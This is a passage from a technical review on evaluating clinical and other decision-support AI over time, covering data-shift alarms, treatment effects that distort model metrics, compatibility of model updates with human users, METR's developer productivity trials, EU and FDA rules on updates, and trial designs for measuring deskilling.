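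Measuring either ranking or calibration requires outcomes, which may arrive late. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested whether a hospital could detect harmful changes in its data without knowing outcomes. They used the records of 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from January 2010 to August 2020. Their model, a neural network for sequential data, used 91 inputs such as blood tests and imaging reports. Every 24 hours it estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within the next two weeks. The researchers simulated its deployment with stored data, so no doctor acted on its predictions.

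Their alarm compares the model's predictions for two groups of patients, such as those admitted before and after a change in laboratory practice:

1. The researchers train the model on patients from the original setting.
2. They run it on other patients from that setting and on patients from the new one, and keep only the predictions. This step, the "black-box shift estimator", reduces dozens of inputs per patient to the model's output. It needs no access to the model's inner workings.
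3. They compare the two sets of predictions using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions.
4. They repeat the comparison with larger samples to see how many patients the alarm needs, and with a moving 14-day window to find out when the change began.

The MMD uses a function *k* that measures how similar two predictions are, for example 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart:

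MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If the old and new predictions come from the same distribution, a new prediction resembles an old one as much as two old ones resemble each other, and the result is zero. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each group but only 0.7 between them, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.4 = 0.2. A statistical test then checks whether a difference of this size could be due to chance. Subasri and colleagues chose this combination because it performed best on artificial shifts created by adding random noise to the data or swapping inputs.

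The alarm detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients admitted from nursing homes or acute care and other patients. It also responded when one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test used to detect heart failure, and D-dimer, a blood test that helps rule out blood clots. It did not respond when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a test for heart damage. A comparison that covers many months can miss a brief change. The alarm found no overall shift for the COVID-19 pandemic, although the 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

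An alarm of this kind does not show whether the model has become less accurate. If younger patients arrive, the model will predict fewer deaths, and those predictions may well be correct. Dolin and colleagues therefore treat monitoring as two statistical tests. One checks whether the data have changed, and the other whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital considers acceptable. The performance test requires correct answers for at least some recent patients. Subasri and colleagues could call the shifts they found "harmful" only because their stored records showed who had died.

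The model can also become unsafe without setting off the alarm. It calculates its predictions from the inputs alone, so comparing predictions won't reveal concept drift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. Suppose a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia among patients who look the same on admission as before. The model's predicted risks for them are now twice as high as they should be, but the alarm doesn't go off.

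*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined a large series of chest X-rays. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring X-ray models, reports that in this study, drift signals based on images and on model outputs could respond differently from overall performance.

When Subasri and colleagues did use the outcomes, they found the largest losses in subgroups. The AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after the changes in blood testing, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. An average over all patients would have hidden losses of this size. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from groups within a single hospital, and the margins of error reflect differences between five training runs of the model, not chance variation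 in which patients the hospital admitted.

Their largest figure needs more caution. They report that during the pandemic a model they updated after each alarm had an AUC 0.44 higher than the unchanged model. Since the AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than guessing. That is hard to reconcile with the absence of an overall shift during the pandemic. Until someone has checked the figure, it shouldn't be used to estimate how much worse a model performs when a hospital doesn't update it.

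### Why successful use can look like decay

Even with complete outcome data, a hospital can misjudge a model its staff use, because treating the patients it flags changes their outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as at risk of sudden deterioration, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of these cases, so the records show only 20 deteriorations. The model's hit rate, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though its predictions have not changed.

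*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* demonstrates the effect in a simulation that starts from a published model and real health records. Its researchers took patients whom the model had flagged but who had received no treatment, and marked some of them as treated, with a probability called the intervention frequency. If such a patient had suffered the bad outcome, they deleted that outcome with a second probability, the intervention effectiveness. In the simplest case, where none of the flagged patients would otherwise have received treatment, the expected hit rate is

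observed hit rate = true hit rate × (1 − frequency × effectiveness)

With a frequency of 1 and an effectiveness of 0.5, this gives the fall from 40% to 20%. In the simulation, the AUC also dropped markedly as both probabilities approached 1. If doctors treated every flagged patient and the treatment always worked, only patients the model had missed would deteriorate, and a useful model would look worse than guessing. The simulation shows that the bias can be large, but its size in a real hospital depends on how often doctors act on the alarms and how well the treatment works.

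The hit rate alone is not enough to tell this success from real decay. The table compares four situations in an invented group of 1,000 patients. The model flags 100 of them in each situation.

| Situation | Flagged patients who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Total | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before doctors use the model | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% |
| Treatment prevents half the flagged cases | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20% |
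| The model gets worse and treatment does nothing | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20% |
| Doctors withhold useful care from flagged patients | 60 | 10 | 70 | 60% |

The hit rate is the same in the second and third rows, but the hospital has prevented 20 deteriorations in one case and none in the other. The total number of deteriorations distinguishes the two cases, as long as the patients are otherwise comparable with those from before. If the hospital has begun to admit sicker patients, the total could stay at 50 even though the programme works.

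The case in the last row is the most dangerous, because the model seems to have improved. For instance, doctors might regard flagged patients as beyond help and stop intensive care early. More of these patients then deteriorate, which appears to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after deployment. It also shows that a fall in ranking ability can mean that the model is helping.

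The same paper concludes that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. If 40% of patients with a predicted risk of 40% deteriorated before doctors used the model, and 40% still do, then using it has not changed the outcome for these patients. If it had led to better treatment, fewer of them would deteriorate, and the model would now overestimate their risk. A hospital that insists on good calibration in routine data would therefore penalise models that improve treatment.

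This complicates the earlier evidence too. When events become rarer and models therefore overestimate risk, the reason may be better care, perhaps with the help of a model. The paper suggests that a low AUC in a published evaluation, such as Wong and colleagues' 2021 study of a widely used sepsis model, may partly reflect successful treatment. It may also mean that the model transferred badly to new hospitals, and the AUC can't show which explanation is right.

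### Correcting for treatment

One way to correct the bias is to estimate what would have happened without treatment and score the model against those estimates. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for heart disease models whose patients may start taking statins, which lower cholesterol. It adapts a method by Xu and colleagues that works with the hazard, the momentary risk of an event for someone who has not yet had one. For each patient who starts statins, the researchers adjust the hazard from then on to what it would have been without the drug. For example, if statins cut the hazard by a quarter, the researchers would divide it by 0.75. They use the adjusted hazard to estimate when the patient would have had the event, then measure ranking and calibration in the usual way.

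The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed effect of treatment. In the deterioration example, a hospital that knows treatment prevents half of all cases can divide the observed 20% by 0.5 to recover the true hit rate of 40%. If it wrongly assumes that treatment prevents only a quarter, it gets 27% and concludes that the model has deteriorated. If it assumes three quarters, it gets 80% and could miss a real decline. Effects measured in clinical trials may not apply, because trial patients often differ from those a model flags.

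The adjustment a model needs also depends on which risk it predicts. Some of the models in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* predict risk without treatment, while others predict risk under a strategy of "do nothing". A hospital that doesn't know which risk its software predicts can't tell which adjustment to apply.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* also discusses causal inference, a family of methods for estimating what would have happened under a different treatment. These methods usually compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. This works if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, and if some patients of each kind went untreated. Both conditions are hard to meet on a ward. Doctors often treat a patient because of something they saw at the bedside but didn't record,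 and the more consistently they act on a model's alarms, the fewer untreated patients remain for comparison.

Correcting the outcomes also leaves part of the problem unsolved. Rotalinti and colleagues describe how early treatment for sepsis can simultaneously change the patient's physiology, the tests that doctors order and how both relate to the diagnosis. A model that reassesses patients every few hours then receives inputs that its own earlier alarms have altered. Several models in one hospital can interfere with each other in the same way. A simulation study summarised in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* found that acting on one model's predictions can make another's obsolete, and that records of patients whose care a model influenced may be unfit for training new models.

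### Measuring the model without the team

Subasri and Dong and their colleagues avoided one part of this problem. No doctor saw the predictions of the models they trained, so those predictions could not change anyone's treatment. But the studies therefore cannot show what doctors would have done with the advice as it got worse. Brajer and colleagues likewise measured the accuracy of predictions, not of the decisions doctors made with them.

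Without that information, nobody can work out how much a decline in the model's performance harms patients. In the invented example from the first section, the same shift reduced the team's accuracy by almost twice as much once the expert accepted nearly all of the AI's advice. The AUC isn't even a starting point for this calculation, because it measures how well a model ranks patients, whereas the team's accuracy depends on the advice the model gives at a particular threshold and whether the doctor follows it.

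The speed of the change may matter as much as its size. Doctors may start to question software that suddenly raises far more alarms, but a neural network that loses about 0.04 of AUC over two years gives them no such warning. To find out whether doctors adjust to a slow decline, a hospital would have to record the model's advice, the doctor's decision and the eventual outcome for the same patients over several years.

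## Comparisons of a model before and after an update

A model whose performance has declined can be retrained or replaced. Even if the new version is more accurate, the team may make worse decisions with it, because users know where the old version tends to fail but not yet where the new one does.

### How a better model can make a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make wrong decisions about some of these patients.

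An invented example with 100 cases shows how a team can become less accurate when its model improves. Version 1 is right on 90 cases and its users catch six of its ten errors, so the team is right on 96. Version 2 corrects nine of the ten old errors but makes five new ones, so it is right on 94. If users still catch 60% of the old kind of error but none of the new kind, they catch 0.6 errors on average. The team is then right on 94.6 cases, 1.4 fewer than before, although the model is right on four more.

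Users already caught 60% of the nine errors that the update corrected, so correcting them prevents only 3.6 wrong decisions. Users catch none of the five new errors, which lead to five wrong decisions. An update harms the team whenever it adds more uncaught errors than it removes.

The figure of 94.6 is based on the assumption that users accept all correct advice, still recognise the old kind of error and learn nothing about the new kind. The table shows the results if they behave differently.

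| What users do with version 2 | New errors caught | Correct team decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Catch none of the new errors | 0 of 5 | 94.6 |
| Catch 28% of the new errors | 1.4 of 5 | 96.0 |
| Catch 60% of the new errors, as with the old ones | 3 of 5 | 97.6 |
| Catch none, and still reject 60% of the advice where version 1 used to fail | 0 of 5 | 89.2 |

In the last row, users reject correct advice on 5.4 of the nine cases that version 2 fixed. Because there are only two possible answers, each rejection gives a wrong final answer.

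Which row applies depends on how users caught the old errors. A radiologist who reads each image before looking at the software's marks may catch new errors about as often as old ones. If she has only learned to distrust the software on dense breast tissue, that rule won't help her catch errors elsewhere, and it becomes harmful once the developer fixes the problem with dense tissue.

### Measuring compatibility

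Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is "backward compatible" if older programs still work with it. They call an update to an AI system locally compatible if the new version is right on every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. A globally compatible update is right on every case the old version got right, whether or not anyone trusted it there. Few updates meet this standard, so they also define a score:

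compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

In the example, version 2 makes five errors among the 90 cases that version 1 got right, so the score is 85/90, or 0.94. The score is high even though the update harms the team, because version 2 makes only six errors in total. If all six were new, the score would still be 84/90, or 0.93. For accurate models, the score therefore varies within a narrow range near 1, and the number of new errors is easier to interpret.

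Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary retraining produces compatible updates by training one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for three tasks (predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans) and two types of model. The second model always ranked cases better than the first, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a model of deaths in hospital, whose second version was wrong on 60% of the cases the first had got right.

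A hospital should expect higher scores than these. If the first model was right at least half the time, a score of 0.40 means that the second was wrong in at least 30% of all cases. Few hospitals would buy such a model, and few updates involve 25 times as much data. But the experiment does show that a new version can rank cases better overall and still get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

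Developers can reduce the number of new errors by changing how they train the model. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × loss on the cases the old version got right

With *λ* = 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts twice. Raising *λ* makes the update more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at first and more as *λ* grows. In the full study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), this trade-off again allowed updates that were more compatible and also more accurate than the old model. The study also discusses training the new model to imitate the old one, but this pushes the new model to copy the old one's mistakes too.

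The penalty protects every correct answer equally, but a new error does the most damage where users have stopped checking. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) therefore tailors the penalty to individual users. On one dataset, which used categories such as husbands and unmarried people in place of individual users, the average change in the trade-off ranged from a 10% improvement to a 6% decline, depending on the method.

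Many medical models estimate a patient's risk and leave the threshold for action to the hospital. Bansal's score doesn't suit them well, because whether such a model is "right" depends on the threshold. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles and Denton, 2023) proposes a measure based on the model's ranking instead. Among pairs of patients whom the old model ranked correctly, giving the one who died a higher risk than the one who survived, it measures how often the new model does the same. On intensive care records, their training method raised this measure by 0.019 compared with existing ways of selecting a model (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035), without making the model worse at ranking patients. Ötles and Denton did not test whether doctors make better decisions with the more compatible model, and a gain of this size might make no difference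 to them.

Changing a model's alarm threshold is also an update, but the new errors are easier to predict. If a hospital lowers the threshold, the model misses fewer cases and its only new errors are false alarms, which doctors can prepare for. Retraining can add both missed cases and false alarms, and these can occur in patients nobody thought to check.

### Experiments with people

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of updates in an online game. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing if they asked for the correct answer instead. Accepting all the advice therefore earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for example on all blue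 squares.

After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update added no new errors (for example, when Marvin now failed only on small blue squares), the workers earned more. When it added new errors, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments explain much of this result. A worker who knew exactly where the old Marvin failed earned an average of 3.2 cents per object. If the update introduced new errors on 10% of all objects, a worker who carried on as before would earn only 1.2 cents. They would gain nothing from the errors the update corrected, because they would still be asking for the answer on those objects. The same update would have done less harm if the penalty for mistakes had been smaller.

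Bansal and colleagues also assigned the game's correct labels at random, which made new errors harder to catch than in expert work. Radiologists can sometimes see that the software is wrong, but the workers could not tell from the object itself that Marvin was wrong. The workers did, however, learn the result of each decision immediately, which radiologists rarely do, so they could adapt within the session.

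Users can adapt more easily if they notice the change. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) tested this with 252 people recruited online, who used face recognition to identify people in photographs from the American Civil War. Each participant searched for eight photographs. Each search used either a 2017 model or a much better 2021 model, chosen at random, and participants weren't told which. The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20.

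Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed since the previous search in only 48.9% of cases. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and 62% of the cases where there was none, so they were inclined to answer "different" and showed no ability to detect an update. Mohanty and colleagues interpret the same results as showing that people were better at noticing a change (57% correct) than at noticing that nothing had changed (38% correct). Participants did rate the new model as more accurate, so people can sense that results are better without realising that the model has changed.

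The update probably helped the team considerably, mostly by showing people more of the correct matches. The new model retrieved 76% of all correct matches, compared with 54% for the old one. Participants found 63% of the correct matches that appeared in their search results, up from 56%, and the share of their identifications that were correct stayed at about 81%. These two measures alone understate the benefit because they leave out correct matches that the model failed to retrieve. Multiplying the share retrieved by the share participants then found gives a rough estimate that people using the new model would find 48% of all correct matches, up from 30%.

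Few of these participants could have formed habits around the old model in eight searches. Mohanty and colleagues also followed ten regular users of the photo identification site for two weeks and let them switch between the two models. The users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and a combination for 19. One user reported a face that the old model ranked second and the new one did not find, which is an incompatible error in a model that was better overall. Ten volunteers are too few to show how often such errors matter.

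Telling people about an update doesn't help much if they assume every update is an improvement. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and avoided lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system proposed a new version of the agent, which could be better or worse. One group received only a notice of the change. The other groups watched the old and new versions play side by side on the board they had just corrected, a random board, or one where the versions' scores differed most. People who saw the largest difference were best at judging whether the update had helped, especially when it had made the agent worse.

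A hospital could similarly show its radiologists cases on which the two versions of its software disagree. It would need to know the correct answers to choose cases where the difference matters. One striking case can also mislead the radiologists, because a version that does much worse on one image may still be better on most others.

### Retraining on outcomes the old model changed

An update can also be less accurate than the version it replaces. As the previous section described, treating the patients a model flags makes the model look worse than it is. If the developer retrains the model on records that include those treated patients, the new version can learn to rate high-risk patients as low-risk.

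Suppose 40% of a group of patients deteriorate without extra treatment, and treatment prevents three-quarters of these cases. Doctors treat every patient whose risk the model puts at 20% or more, and no others. The developer trains each new version on records from when the previous version was in use.

| Version | Risk in its training records | Does it flag the group? | Patients who deteriorate while it is in use |
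|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained before any model was in use) | 40% | Yes | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | No | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 10% |

Version 2 no longer raises the alarm for these patients because the earlier alarms worked. The usual test, on records held back from the same period, won't reveal the problem, because the developer will find that 10% of these patients deteriorated, as version 2 predicts, and conclude that it is well calibrated.

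Adding the new records to the old ones only postpones the error. If each period contributes the same number of patients, version 2 estimates the group's risk at 25% and version 3 at 20%, so both still flag the group. Version 4 estimates it at 17.5% and no longer flags the group. To avoid the problem, the developer needs to estimate the risk without treatment, which is as difficult for retraining as it is for monitoring.

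The harm from version 2 depends on how many of these patients doctors recognise and treat without an alarm. If they treated half, 25% of the group would deteriorate instead of 40%. Doctors who had lost the ability to recognise these patients, or had come to take a missing alarm as reassurance, would prevent less of the harm.

The example is deliberately extreme, since real doctors don't follow every alarm and few treatments work this well. If the treatment were weaker or doctors followed fewer alarms, retraining would still lower the predicted risk, but perhaps not below the threshold. The same danger appears in the simulation study summarised by the University of Michigan. To keep retraining from also harming performance on rare conditions, Guan and colleagues suggest mixing old cases into the new training data or leaving important parts of the model unchanged. Cases from before the model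 was in use could help with both problems, as long as those patients still resemble current ones.

### Hosted language models

A hospital that runs its own software usually decides when to install an update. A hosted language model runs on its provider's servers, and the provider can change it without the user doing anything. Users may then not know when the model changed, and they may lose access to the old version, which they need to count the errors the update introduced.

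Guan and colleagues describe a study that asked GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, questions from a radiology training exam, then asked them again several months later. GPT-4 chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Guan and colleagues also cite a broader evaluation of GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5, in which performance changed on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and GPT-4 became worse at following instructions.

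A changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on both dates and changes 25.5% of its answers. The number that went from right to wrong must equal the number that went from wrong to right, and could be anywhere from zero to nearly 13. There could therefore be more than twice as many new errors as in the worked example, with no change in the score. Language models can also answer the same question differently without an update, because they usually choose their words partly at random. To separate this variation from the effect of an update, researchers would have to ask each question several times on each date.

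### METR's developer trials

Some of the best-documented evidence on how quickly a result can go out of date comes from programming. METR, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial and then tried to repeat it with newer tools. Its trials measured how long developers took, not whether an expert's final decision was correct, so the results don't transfer directly to radiologists or judges.

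The first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Economists had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

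Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers on the same kind of work. To find out, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they correspond to these times:

| Developers | Time with AI | Confidence interval |
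|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 119 minutes | 102 to 139 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 82 minutes | 62 to 109 |
| Second trial, new developers | 96 minutes | 85 to 109 |

Both estimates from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. The change from 119 to 82 minutes is larger than chance would usually produce, according to a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. But it can't be attributed to better tools alone, because only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and they may also have become more practised with AI.

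The developers' unwillingness to work without AI weakened the comparison further. More of them declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work unaided. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

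METR thinks these problems hide some of the benefit, since the missing people and tasks are probably those where AI helps most. It concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, tests how much this selection could matter. It arrives at a speedup of about 20%, but it uses assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, so the figure is not a best estimate.

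The trial also can't rule out that developers who have used AI every day for a year may have become slower without it. If so, the gap between work with and without AI would grow even if the tools stayed the same. One participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, which may describe a loss of skill or just impatience with a slower method. To tell these apart, METR would need to compare the developers' unaided speed with that of similar developers who had not been using AI.

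Surveys don't require people who are willing to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates, which can be wrong. In the first trial, developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by a fifth when it had increased it by about that much, so survey answers can't replace measurements. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much more value they created with AI, and O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that they put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Those answers also describe value rather than speed. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard that they would otherwise have skipped creates more value, but saves no time on existing work.

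The 19% slowdown is still a sound result for those developers and the tools of early 2025. By the time METR tried to update it, AI use had spread so far that the same kind of trial no longer produced a reliable estimate.

### Rules on changes to approved systems

A medical regulator has to decide which updates need new evidence. Requiring a full new approval for every small change would give manufacturers a reason not to update a model whose performance is declining, but if no change needed new approval, hospitals could soon be using a version other than the one approved.

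The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles model updates through predetermined change control plans. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, each plan sets out the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will validate them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The manufacturer is responsible for carrying out the plan.

The EU's AI Act will probably class most medical AI as high-risk, so it must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Both approaches therefore make it easier to introduce changes the manufacturer planned in advance.

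Rotalinti and colleagues give August 2027 as the end of the Act's phase-in, but the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Both fall before spring 2029, when the hospital board from the first section reviews its screening programme.

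Neither approach, as described here, expressly calls for a new test of the team. The three parts of the FDA plan concern changes to the model, and the definition of a substantial modification concerns the system's compliance and purpose. A manufacturer could include doctors when it validates an update, but it could also test the model alone. In that case, version 2 from the worked example would pass, because it is right on 94 cases instead of 90. The plan for reversing bad updates wouldn't help, because the model's own performance has improved and only the team's has fallen.

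## How deskilling and over-reliance are measured

As the first section explained, an AI system can look more valuable simply because the experts who use it have lost skill. To measure how much the system adds, researchers need to compare people with different histories of AI use.

### Four effects of AI assistance

Besides the skilling and habituation effects introduced earlier, Wang and Baiocchi define a global effect and an immediate effect. Each of the four effects is a comparison between two groups on the same date. In an invented example, radiologists who have never had AI are right in 80% of cases, rising to 88% the first time they use it. Long-standing users are right in 85% of cases with AI and 76% when they have just lost it.

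| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Long-standing users with AI, against people who have never had it | 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05 |
| Immediate, δ | First-time users with AI, against people who have never had it | 0.88 − 0.80 = +0.08 |
| Habituation, Δ | Long-standing users with AI, against first-time users with AI | 0.85 − 0.88 = −0.03 |
| Skilling, λ | Long-standing users who have just lost AI, against people who have never had it | 0.76 − 0.80 = −0.04 |

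The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ). AI still helps these radiologists, but less than it did at first, and they have become worse without it. A trial that measured only the global effect would miss both changes. Long-standing users do nine points better with AI than without it. This gap equals τ − λ, so five of the nine points are a benefit of the AI and four are lost skill.

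The harm from the lost skill depends on how often the radiologists have to work alone. In the example, the hospital would do worse overall than if it had never adopted the AI only if the AI were unavailable in more than 55% of cases. This assumes the AI stays as accurate as it is now.

The habituation effect also helps explain why a benefit shrinks. Suppose AI adds eight points in the first month of a trial and five in the twelfth. If radiologists who start using it in the twelfth month gain eight points, the long-standing users have lost three points through habituation. If the newcomers gain only five, habituation isn't the cause, and researchers should look for a change in the patients or in the radiologists' general experience.

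The skilling effect can be negative even when nobody has become worse. If the radiologists without AI improved from 76% to 80% through practice while the AI users stayed at 76%, λ would also be −0.04. The AI users would have missed out on learning, which is not deskilling. To distinguish missed learning from deskilling, researchers have to test everyone's unaided performance before anyone starts using the AI.

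Researchers can't infer unaided skill from how well people work with AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that assisted and unaided performance were negatively correlated in a game-playing experiment. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that, in a study of logic puzzles, people's scores with AI overestimated their later scores without it.

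### The stepped double wedge trial

To estimate all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people start treatment at different dates, which the researchers assign at random. The new design adds people who have the AI from the beginning and lose it at different dates, as well as people who always or never have it. With three periods, there are six groups:

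| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – |
| Start in period 2 | – | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | – | – | AI |
| Stop in period 2 | AI | – | – |
| Stop in period 3 | AI | AI | – |

In period 3, the global effect is the difference between "always" and "never". The immediate effect is the difference between "start in period 3" and "never", and habituation is the difference between "always" and "start in period 3". The skilling effect is the difference between "stop in period 3" and "never".

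Wang and Baiocchi define the skilling effect by the first decision people make after losing the AI, so it may include some temporary difficulty adjusting. The group that stopped using the AI in period 2 has worked alone for longer, so it can help show whether the loss lasts. If its members have caught up with the "never" group by period 3, the loss was short-lived.

The main disadvantage is that the trial needs many people. Under Wang and Baiocchi's formula for dividing up participants, only about six of 20 people in a five-period trial would ever have the AI taken away, one or two of them at each date. To detect a fall from 80% to 76% with 80% power, researchers would need about 1,700 decisions from people who had just lost the AI and as many from people who had never had it. The real number would be higher, because this calculation assumes that all decisions are independent, and decisions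 by the same person resemble each other. If researchers only want the global effect, it's more efficient to assign each person to have the AI throughout or not at all.

People may also decline to take part because they don't want to work without AI, as METR found with programmers. Colleagues can also influence each other, for example when a radiologist working without AI hears from others what the software tends to miss. When this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole sites, which requires still more participants.

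The design also assumes that the algorithm stays fixed. Suppose the developer installs a new version after period 2. In period 3, the "always" group has two periods of experience with the old version, and the people who start in period 3 have none. The difference between them now includes the harm from having learned the old version's weaknesses, which also affected the players in Bansal and colleagues' game. Random assignment keeps the comparison fair, but the result applies to one sequence of versions and may not hold after the next update.

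### Why randomising each case misleads

In a cheaper design, researchers choose at random, for each case, whether the expert sees the AI's advice. Every expert then works both with and without AI, so differences between experts affect the comparison less. But the estimate is biased if seeing advice on some cases changes how experts handle the others.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, demonstrate this for judges who see a risk score when they decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. In one of their models, judges take more notice of the score the more often they see it. Suppose that judges who disagree with its recommendation follow it anyway with this probability:

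0.5 + 0.4 × share of earlier cases in which they saw a score

A judge who sees the score in every case follows it in 90% of disagreements, and a judge who sees it in half of all cases follows it in 70%. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by ten percentage points, introducing the score everywhere would raise it by nine, but the estimate from a trial that shows the score in half of the cases would be seven. A larger trial of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it, because judges would still see the score only half the time.

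The bias can also go the other way. In another of Raji and Liu's models, judges can act on only so many high-risk warnings, so they follow the score less as they see more warnings. Suppose the plus sign in the formula becomes a minus sign, the share counts only cases with a high-risk warning, and the score gives half of all defendants such a warning. Introducing the score everywhere would then raise the detention rate by three points, but the trial's estimate would be four.

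Both models simplify how judges behave, and Raji and Liu did not use data from real judges to estimate how strong the modelled effects are. They also examined data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only in even-numbered cases. Imai and colleagues, who ran the trial, had tested whether the score in one case affected decisions in others and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu object that this test varied only the order of the cases. The judge always saw the score in about half of them, so the test could not detect whether changing that proportion would affect decisions.

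Randomising people instead of cases removes this bias but makes the estimate less precise. Wang and Baiocchi simulated this trade-off, assuming that people agree with the AI more often as they get used to it. If full exposure raised agreement by 20 percentage points, the stepped double wedge had the smaller overall error once the trial had about 175 participants. If it raised agreement by five points, the trial needed about 3,700 participants. A small trial that randomises cases can therefore come closer to the global effect despite its bias. But it can't measure habituation or skilling unless researchers make strong assumptions about how people adapt.

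### What existing trials have measured

The 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review come from 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. In every trial, at least one person used the algorithm more than once, but only the 51 trials mentioned earlier (18.6%) dealt with the effects of repeated use. Researchers ran 206 of the trials in a laboratory or with written case descriptions, and 68 in real working conditions. Only two used even an ordinary stepped-wedge design.

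Most of the trials were also too small to detect a modest loss of skill. They had a median of 89 participants and a median of 28 decisions per participant. A trial with both median values would have about 2,500 decisions, fewer than the 3,400 needed in the example above, and a stepped double wedge would use only some of them to estimate the skilling effect.

The figure of 18.6% is approximate. Wang and Baiocchi used Elicit, an AI tool for literature reviews, to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. Wang then checked the data by hand and changed the entry on repeated use for 36 trials, in 22 cases from "no" to "yes". Screening with Elicit may also have excluded relevant papers. Even so, the share would have to be several times higher to show that trials usually deal with repeated use.

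### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

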